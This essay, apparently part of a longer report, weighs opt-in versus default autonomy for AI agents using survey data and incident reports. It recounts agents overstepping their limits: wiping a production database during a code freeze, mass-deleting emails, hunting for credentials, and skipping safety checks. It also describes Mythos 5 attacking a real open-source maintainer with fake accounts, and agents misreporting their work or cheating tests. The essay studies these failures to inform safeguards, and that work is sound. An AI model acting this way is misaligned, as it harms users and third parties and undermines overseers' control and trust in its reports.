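Other polls found different results. ConsumerAffairs (2026) reports a survey by the marketing firm Croud in which 69% of Americans would let AI buy something without approving the individual transaction. In Gartner's (2026) survey of 322 US consumers, at most 11% would let AI make purchase decisions, even for household supplies. Wording probably explains some of this range. Someone willing to let an agent reorder their usual detergent could say yes to Croud's question but no to Gartner's, if they took a "purchase decision" to mean choosing the brand. But wording may not explain the whole difference, because YouGov's question also allowed for small amounts and at most 20% of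 its respondents accepted any unapproved spending. YouGov is an established pollster and asked about approval directly, so its figure is the better guide.

Even so, a question that mentions "final approval" may prompt people to demand it. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 US adults who had used AI how much of a task they would hand to a system that could do all of it. Each person judged nine everyday tasks. They would hand over the entire task in 15% of cases and none of it in 16%. People who wanted at least some help then described that help in their own words. One wanted an agent to find appointment times but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment".

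Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often want to keep oversight or the final decision, but only 8.8% of the usable descriptions explicitly mentioned keeping approval, choice or control. People weren't asked about approval, so leaving it out doesn't mean they would give it up. Still, approval is evidently not the first thing most people think of when they imagine an agent doing a job for them.

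### Whether experience changes the answer

People who use AI more are much more willing to let it act alone. In YouGov's June poll, 52% of those who used AI at least daily would let it negotiate a major purchase without oversight, compared with 8% of those who never used it. Younger people are also more willing. Practical Ecommerce cites an Ipsos survey from February 2026 in which 27% of Gen Z respondents would let an agent choose and buy a product without approval, compared with 4% of Gen X and younger Boomers.

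Some of this may be self-selection, because people who distrust AI tend not to use it. Wheeler and colleagues partly accounted for this by controlling for trust, attitudes and general AI use. People who had already used AI for a task still wanted it to do more of that task, but only by about a sixth of a step on a five-step scale. How often they used language models in general made no detectable difference. Perhaps people learn to trust an agent one task at a time, so whether someone has spent a year asking a chatbot for recipes does little to predict whether they want an agent to pay their bills.

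Frequent AI users don't agree with one another either. Nearly half of the daily users in YouGov's survey did not say they would let AI negotiate alone, so no default would suit nearly everyone, even in a product used only by daily users.

### Whether a product can learn when to ask

An agent could in principle learn each user's limits. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) recruited 205 US participants, later excluding two, to train an imaginary assistant on a website built for the study. The assistant made 20 requests to share personal data, in areas such as travel, health and finance. For example, it might request a Social Security number to retrieve last year's tax filing. Participants could say yes or no, and choose whether to make the answer permanent or be asked again next time. Five of the requests included data that the assistant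 didn't need.

Participants chose "always share" 33.8% of the time and "never share" 10.7% of the time. In the other 55.5% of cases, they wanted to be asked again. "Always share" was most common for entertainment (55.6%) and least common for finance (22.2%), but the subject alone didn't predict the choice well. Within travel, participants chose "always share" 43.9% of the time for calendars but only 17.8% of the time for cloud storage, which held documents such as passport scans.

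Almost all participants gave the same answer about their music listening history, but they split nearly evenly over account credentials. Older participants gave fewer permanent permissions, participants who knew AI well were more willing to share, and men and women hardly differed.

People's beliefs about what the task required also had a large effect. They shared data about 78% of the time when they wrongly believed the assistant needed it, and still shared it about 38% of the time when they correctly judged that it didn't. Mistakes by the assistant did make people warier. When it asked for unnecessary data, 79% of participants issued at least one permanent refusal, compared with 68% when it asked only for what it needed, even though they saw a third as many such requests.

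Wu and colleagues then built a model to predict permanent answers from a person's earlier choices, personal details and similarity to other participants. It was right 85.1% of the time. A program that always shared would have been right 69.3% of the time, because participants had chosen to share in 5,244 of the 7,563 decisions used. With no record of a person's earlier choices, the model's accuracy was 66.9%, slightly worse than always sharing, but it protected much of the data that people wanted to keep private. Choices from one to four earlier requests raised its accuracy to 77.7%.

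The full model still approved 15.2% of the sharing that people had refused. When it decided only the cases it was most confident about, its accuracy rose to 94.4%, but those were just 26% of the total. Out of 100 requests, it would get one or two wrong and leave 74 for the user.

A more basic problem with using such a model to decide when to interrupt is that Wu and colleagues trained and tested it only on "always" and "never" answers. Its accuracy therefore doesn't show whether it could recognise the requests that people want to decide case by case. Participants also often shared more than a task needed, so a model that copied them perfectly would overshare too.

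### When people don't use the control they ask for

What users say they want often conflicts with what they do, so neither can settle the argument alone. For example, Yan's participants approved many requests of kinds they had earlier ruled out. Some people also report already giving up control. In EY's (2026) survey of more than 18,000 people in 23 markets, 16% said that in the previous six months they had used AI systems that act without human intervention, though respondents may have understood "without human intervention" in very different ways.

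One explanation for the gap between what people say in surveys and what they click is that they want the right to refuse more than they want to examine every request. Another is that they answer surveys imagining a serious mistake but see prompts while trying to finish some work. A vendor can exploit this ambiguity by citing clicks to justify removing prompts or surveys to justify keeping them.

Asking users about an agent's real actions afterwards would give better evidence. A vendor could show a user ten things the agent did last week and ask which ones it should have checked first. The user would know what had happened and wouldn't be in the middle of a job. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 57.9% of respondents wanted lasting records of what their agents had done, and such records would make this kind of review possible.

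### Which default these answers favour

Almost all users grant read-only access more readily, but most refuse ever to share sensitive data, so no single default fits them. For spending and messages, the evidence favours asking. Most people say they want to be asked before a purchase, and a vendor that stopped asking everyone would be overruling them. For these actions, the charge that asking is paternalistic is weak as a claim about the majority.

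The case against conservative defaults still has some force on behalf of a minority of users. Up to a fifth of YouGov's respondents would let an agent spend some money without approval, and they have a fair complaint if the product won't let them. Mandatory approval requests like ChatGPT's are harder to defend than a conservative default that users can change.

Where people disagree strongly, as they do about account credentials, asking at first use looks better than presetting an answer. Carroll and colleagues' model favours active choice when people disagree in this way. But users may just say they want to be asked, as Yan's participants mostly did. Only 18.6% of their rules settled anything in advance, compared with 44.5% of the answers Wu and colleagues collected.

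The two studies covered different decisions, and Wu and colleagues encouraged permanent answers by telling participants they were training an assistant. But Wu and colleagues also asked much more specific questions. It is easier to decide whether a tax program may always have one number than whether an agent may ever "access private information". So a product should probably ask when a real case comes up, and offer a narrow rule.

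After someone approves a grocery order, for example, the agent could offer to repeat orders from that shop without asking, up to $25 each. Most Americans would set similar limits, restricting shopping agents to smaller purchases or brands approved in advance, according to Ipsos' *How Americans feel about AI shopping agents*.

A preference setting is not enough to handle deletion. One practitioner who was wary of letting agents delete files relied on backups and version control to recover from mistakes. The researchers recommend that a prompt show whether the user can undo the action. An agent could then delete recoverable files without asking, and ask before deleting the rest. Even someone who wants to be asked about permanent deletions may approve the wrong one, so automated review should also check the command.

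## Incident reports as evidence for keeping autonomy opt-in

The strongest evidence for caution comes from agents that have already done damage. The largest collection of cases is *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, which analyses 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 205 came from GitHub, where developers report software faults, and the rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a US government database of security flaws. The researchers excluded duplicates and any case in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

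Only 158 of the reports describe confirmed harm. Another 49 demonstrate a possible attack, and 83 describe a flaw without showing that it hurt anyone. In the first two groups, agents overwrote files in 44% of reports, deleted them in 39%, and leaked secrets such as access keys in 17%. The harm reached beyond the project folder in 42% of these reports. Where a report made clear whether the user could recover, 40% of the losses were at least partly permanent and 31% were easy to reverse.

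The researchers blamed the model in 168 reports, the program around the model in 218, and the user's review of actions in 105, with many reports counted more than once. Ordinary mistakes were far more common than attacks. The model did something the user didn't want in 130 reports and followed planted instructions in 21. In 77 reports, a restriction on the agent's built-in tools failed because the agent could do the same thing with a shell command. For example, an agent that couldn't open a file with its reading tool could print its contents in the terminal. Some users therefore had a cautious setting that didn't do what they thought it did.

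### Why both sides can cite the same reports

In 80 reports, the user had let actions run without approval, and in 31 a prompt appeared but didn't show what the command would do. A total of 105 reports involve at least one of these problems, so six must involve both.

A defender of conservative defaults can point to the 80 incidents in which nobody looked at the action before it ran, because a prompt would have given the user at least a chance to refuse. A critic can reply that most of these users presumably started with prompts and turned them off, so the default had already failed to protect them. The critic can also cite the 31 incidents in which the user was asked and it didn't help.

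One of the reports supports arguments both for and against conservative defaults. A Cursor user switched off delete protection so that the agent could remove some duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. The protection would have prevented the loss, but it also blocked an ordinary task.

We can't tell from the number 80 alone whether automatic approval is more dangerous, because that depends on how many sessions used it. The table below shows how the answer changes with the share of sessions assumed to have used it.

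| Assumed share of sessions with automatic approval | Reports per session, compared with other sessions |
|---|---|
| 10% | 3.4 times as many |
| 25% | 1.1 times as many |
| 50% | 0.4 times as many |

The closest published figure for how often people use automatic approval is Anthropic's finding that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in bypass mode. That rate would make automatic approval look hardly riskier than other settings, but it covers only one product and was published after the reports had been collected. People may also mention their settings in only some reports. The 80 cases show that harm happens without approval, but they are weak evidence of how much harm approval prevents.

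The researchers' own remedy is a file system that holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them, and prompts the user during the session only about sensitive access, such as reading a private key. In eight of 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage. In the other three, the changes were still waiting for the user's decision. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as usual (99%) with fewer interruptions. The researchers tested their own system, and it can't hold back an email or a change to a remote database. But many of the 290 reports concern local files, and for those it removes much of the reason for asking permission first.

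### Instructions that nothing enforced

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from Replit, whose service lets people create software by describing it. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning that the agent should change nothing without permission. The agent wiped the live database anyway, including records on more than 1,200 executives. It then told Lemkin that the data could not be recovered, but he restored it.

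The freeze existed only as text in the conversation. The agent had full access to the live database, and no approval prompt appeared. A clear prompt would probably have helped, since Lemkin was watching closely and had every reason to refuse. But according to messages from the agent that Lemkin posted, the command was `npm run db:push`, which developers routinely use to update a database's structure. Lemkin might well have approved a prompt that showed only those words. Replit responded by separating test databases from live ones, which protects the data even if nobody reads a prompt. It also promised a mode in which the agent could plan without acting.

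The second case looks even more like an argument for asking first. In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's AI laboratory, connected an agent called OpenClaw to her main email inbox. TechBriefly's *openclaw ai agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for meta director* (2026) quotes her instruction to suggest what to archive or delete but "don't action until I tell you to". The agent deleted more than 200 emails. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer hosting it.

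Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* traces the failure to a summary that left out Yue's instruction. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so in a long session the program replaces earlier material with a summary (compaction). Similar failures appear elsewhere. The file study found 28 reports in which an instruction disappeared this way and 38 in which the model still had the instruction and disregarded it.

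An enforced approval prompt would probably have saved the emails. A command in the screenshot that Willison reproduced is labeled a "nuclear option" for everything older than a certain date, and few people would approve that by accident. Only Yue was harmed, and she could probably recover most of the messages because the command moved them to the trash, where Gmail normally keeps them for 30 days.

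Lemkin and Yue had already told their agents to ask before acting, although people often cite their cases as proof that agents should do so. They lacked a control outside the model, such as manual approval or an email account that can't delete anything. Yan concludes from Yue's case that an instruction in plain language isn't necessarily an enforced limit.

Yue's case also weakens two earlier arguments. One was that people who deliberately switch autonomy on have accepted the risk. Yue works on AI safety and chose to connect the agent, but she had accepted a much smaller risk than the one she got. The other was that users can choose a permission mode sensibly after a few sessions, but users may not learn from easy work how an agent fails on harder work. OpenClaw had behaved well for weeks on a small test inbox, and the larger inbox made the session long enough for compaction to drop the instruction.

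### Overreach in Anthropic's own log

Anthropic's internal incident log is less dramatic but in some ways more useful, because it covers people using an agent at work. Besides the deleted branches, Anthropic describes an agent that uploaded an engineer's access token to a shared computing cluster and another that tried to change the structure of a production database. One agent hit a login error and started searching configuration files for other credentials. Another tried again after a safety check stopped a software release, this time using an option that skipped the check.

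Anthropic doesn't say which permission mode these employees were using. But employees had refused some of the 52 actions Anthropic used to test auto mode, which makes this the only one of the four cases with direct evidence that approval prompts work in practice. Anthropic doesn't say how many they refused, so it could be a few or most of them.

A prompt would have helped with some of these actions more than others. An engineer would probably notice an attempt to skip a safety check. It's less clear that a prompt would have helped the user who asked an agent to "cancel my job". The agent looked through the jobs on a shared cluster, chose the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it. If the prompt shows only a job number, the user has to remember whether that number is theirs. Auto mode's classifier can't see the list of jobs either, and Anthropic designed it to block the deletion.

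Several of these actions threatened the user's colleagues rather than the user, and a user's consent counts for least when others bear the risk. The actions also differ in how reversible they are. An administrator can cancel an exposed token and issue another, but can't be sure that nobody used it in the meantime. A cancelled job can be restarted, but may lose days of computing.

### A test that reached real people

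The most alarming case occurred in a test rather than in customer use. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave several models a hacking challenge on a simulated company network. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the testers deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Nine of the 10 were among the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms.

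In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project, then created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI had set up some runs badly, so the agent wrongly concluded there was no permitted way to finish the challenge. But agents also attacked in runs where they had the right instructions.

In AISI's October follow-up report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tried to find out what would have stopped the model. They recreated the moment before it submitted the code, using simulated tools so that nobody could get hurt. They then edited the summary of earlier work that the model was continuing from, adding up to 16 pieces of information showing that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Mythos 5 carried on attacking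 in every sample. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

When the researchers only asked the model about the attack, its answers were much better. After about four edits on average, it usually said that attacking would harm a real person and was out of scope. Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where they gave that answer. The exception was Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5, though its reasoning more often included the suspicion that it was being tested, which may explain part of the improvement.

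Some products let the agent decide when to ask the user, and Mythos 5's behaviour suggests that this is a poor safeguard on a long, difficult task. It also gives some support to automated review, since a second model answers a direct question about one action and isn't in the middle of the job. That reviewer would still need the facts, because with few edits, Mythos 5 often claimed that the maintainer was simulated even when asked directly. A reviewer could also accept the agent's excuses if it read them, and Järviniemi and colleagues report that one of Anthropic's monitors would probably have missed an earlier incident for this reason. Auto mode's classifier doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which should help.

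The incident is weaker evidence about default settings than it first appears. The testers had chosen full autonomy, so it was already opt-in, and they had removed safeguards that customers get. There were no approval prompts, and nobody could have sat through 122 long runs to answer them. Anyone who understood the malicious code would very likely have refused a request to approve it, but a tester would have had to be there to answer.

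A human approval step did stop the attack, though. Open-source projects require a maintainer to approve a stranger's code, and this maintainer was reviewing one proposed change to their own software, which they had good reason to care about. A user facing an agent's fiftieth approval prompt of the day reviews it under much worse conditions. UK AISI was still uneasy about how much had depended on human vigilance. It now requires its testers to justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default, so an expert organisation has adopted a more conservative default for its own agents.

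### One default for very different models

Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions that AISI counted, which suggests that the right default may depend on the model. The AI security company Gray Swan launched a more systematic comparison, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, in December 2026. It measures how often agents from 20 models cheat in 25 scenarios based on ordinary work, either by fooling the measure of success instead of doing the job properly or by doing something they shouldn't to get it done. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a large file that another team was using, then finished without reporting it.

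OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Rates can differ widely even between models from the same company.

Suppose, as a rough illustration, that one in 10,000 of the best model's actions is harmful, and that the worst model's rate is 78 times as high, in line with the cheating rates. Suppose also that a user catches 59.6% of harmful actions, as Yan's participants did, and that each prompt costs 10 cents of their time. Compared with bypass mode, prompting is then worthwhile with the best model only if a harmful action would cost more than about $1,680. With the worst model, the threshold is about $21. For many ordinary tasks, a default that makes sense for one model would therefore be a bad choice for the other.

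The real ratio could be very different, because Gray Swan chose scenarios in which cheating is possible, and most everyday actions give a model no reason to cheat. Cheating also isn't the same as doing damage. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports the view that cheating predicts damage, but a ranking on one test may not hold on another. In July, all five leading models that AISI tested for cheating on cyber tasks cheated, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026).

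Newer models aren't reliably safer. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that this model attacked outside targets more often than two earlier OpenAI models did. A vendor that relaxes its default after testing one model therefore can't assume that the default suits the next one. Since companies now replace their models every few months, vendors would have to repeat the tests for each release.

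A product that offers several models could tie the permission mode to the model, so that choosing a less reliable one restores permission prompts or tightens the sandbox. Users might find this confusing, and some would blame the model for the interruptions. An alternative is to use one default that is safe enough for the least reliable model, but then users of the other models would see more prompts than they need. Varying the sandbox seems better than varying the prompts, because users don't have to keep adjusting how carefully they read.

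### What incident reports leave out

None of these reports includes a count of the sessions in which nothing went wrong. The file study has 97 reports about Claude Code, 61 about Codex and 37 about Cursor, but these counts don't show that Claude Code is the most dangerous of the three. It may have more users, or users more inclined to report faults in public.

Reporting is uneven in ways that could favour either side. When a user reads a prompt and refuses a bad command, there is usually nothing to report, so collections of incidents leave out most of the successes of manual approval. But people may be embarrassed to admit that they approved a command that wiped their files, and a story about an out-of-control agent is more likely to spread than one about an inattentive user. People also can't report harm they never notice. In 8% of the file reports where the researchers could tell, the affected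 user remained unaware of the harm, usually because the agent had leaked a secret. These cases are known only because security researchers described them.

Even a company with complete records can overlook serious incidents. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real systems during hacking tests in which they were supposed to have no internet access. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that in one case, the model couldn't reach the fictional company it was meant to attack, so it found and broke into the website of a real company with the same name. Anthropic said its normal safeguards would have blocked this.

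Anthropic had found three such incidents in about 141,000 transcripts. The company's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking, and found no other incidents as bad.

These incident rates depend heavily on the denominator. Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is one in 47,000. Four in 481 million is one in 120 million, which sounds about 2,500 times safer. The second rate is low mainly because in most of those transcripts the model had no opportunity to attack a real system. Neither figure measures how often an agent will do serious harm on a customer's laptop, where the model has its usual safeguards but can also reach real files and accounts.

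### Harm too rare to show up in averages

Defenders of opt-in worry most about the harms with the least evidence. Of the four cases here, one ended with a restored database, one with some emails in the trash, and the AISI test with a refused code change. The fourth, Anthropic's log, mostly lists things that agents tried to do. A critic could reasonably say that these are weak grounds for slowing down millions of people.

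Defenders can reply that averages from ordinary use would look reassuring even if the danger were real. Suppose that letting an agent act alone saves $5 of a user's time per session, but one session in a million does $10 million of damage. The damage averages $10 per session, so autonomy loses $5 per session. But a trial of 100,000 sessions would have about a 90% chance of including no such disaster, and the vendor would report a clear gain. Even a million sessions without a disaster would be consistent with a true rate of up to about three per million. At ten million sessions a week, that could mean 30 disasters every week.

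This applies to most of the evidence for loosening defaults, including the comparison of flagged Claude Code sessions, and to testing before release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that the model's most worrying behaviour emerged only after Anthropic had begun using it internally, not in the 24-hour review beforehand. The institute concludes that developers should release models in stages and watch them closely in use. An opt-in period is one way to do that, since it exposes fewer people while the vendor is still learning how the agent fails.

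The weakness of this reply is that anyone can justify any precaution by imagining a sufficiently terrible accident. The incidents help because they show that agents do take these kinds of action, and that some of the people in charge of them were experts who didn't see it coming. But we can't use them to estimate how likely such an accident is. Defenders also have to show that the default would change the outcome, since manual approval doesn't prevent a disaster if the user would approve the command anyway.

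Opt-in may also reduce exposure by less than the share of users who leave autonomy off. Suppose that 70% of users never switch it on, but the other 30% do 80% of the work that could go disastrously wrong, because they are the ones with access to production systems. Opt-in would then prevent at most 20% of the disasters that would occur if everyone's agent acted autonomously. The default doesn't protect users who switch autonomy on, so they need other safeguards, such as an account that can't delete the live database or a maintainer who reads the code.
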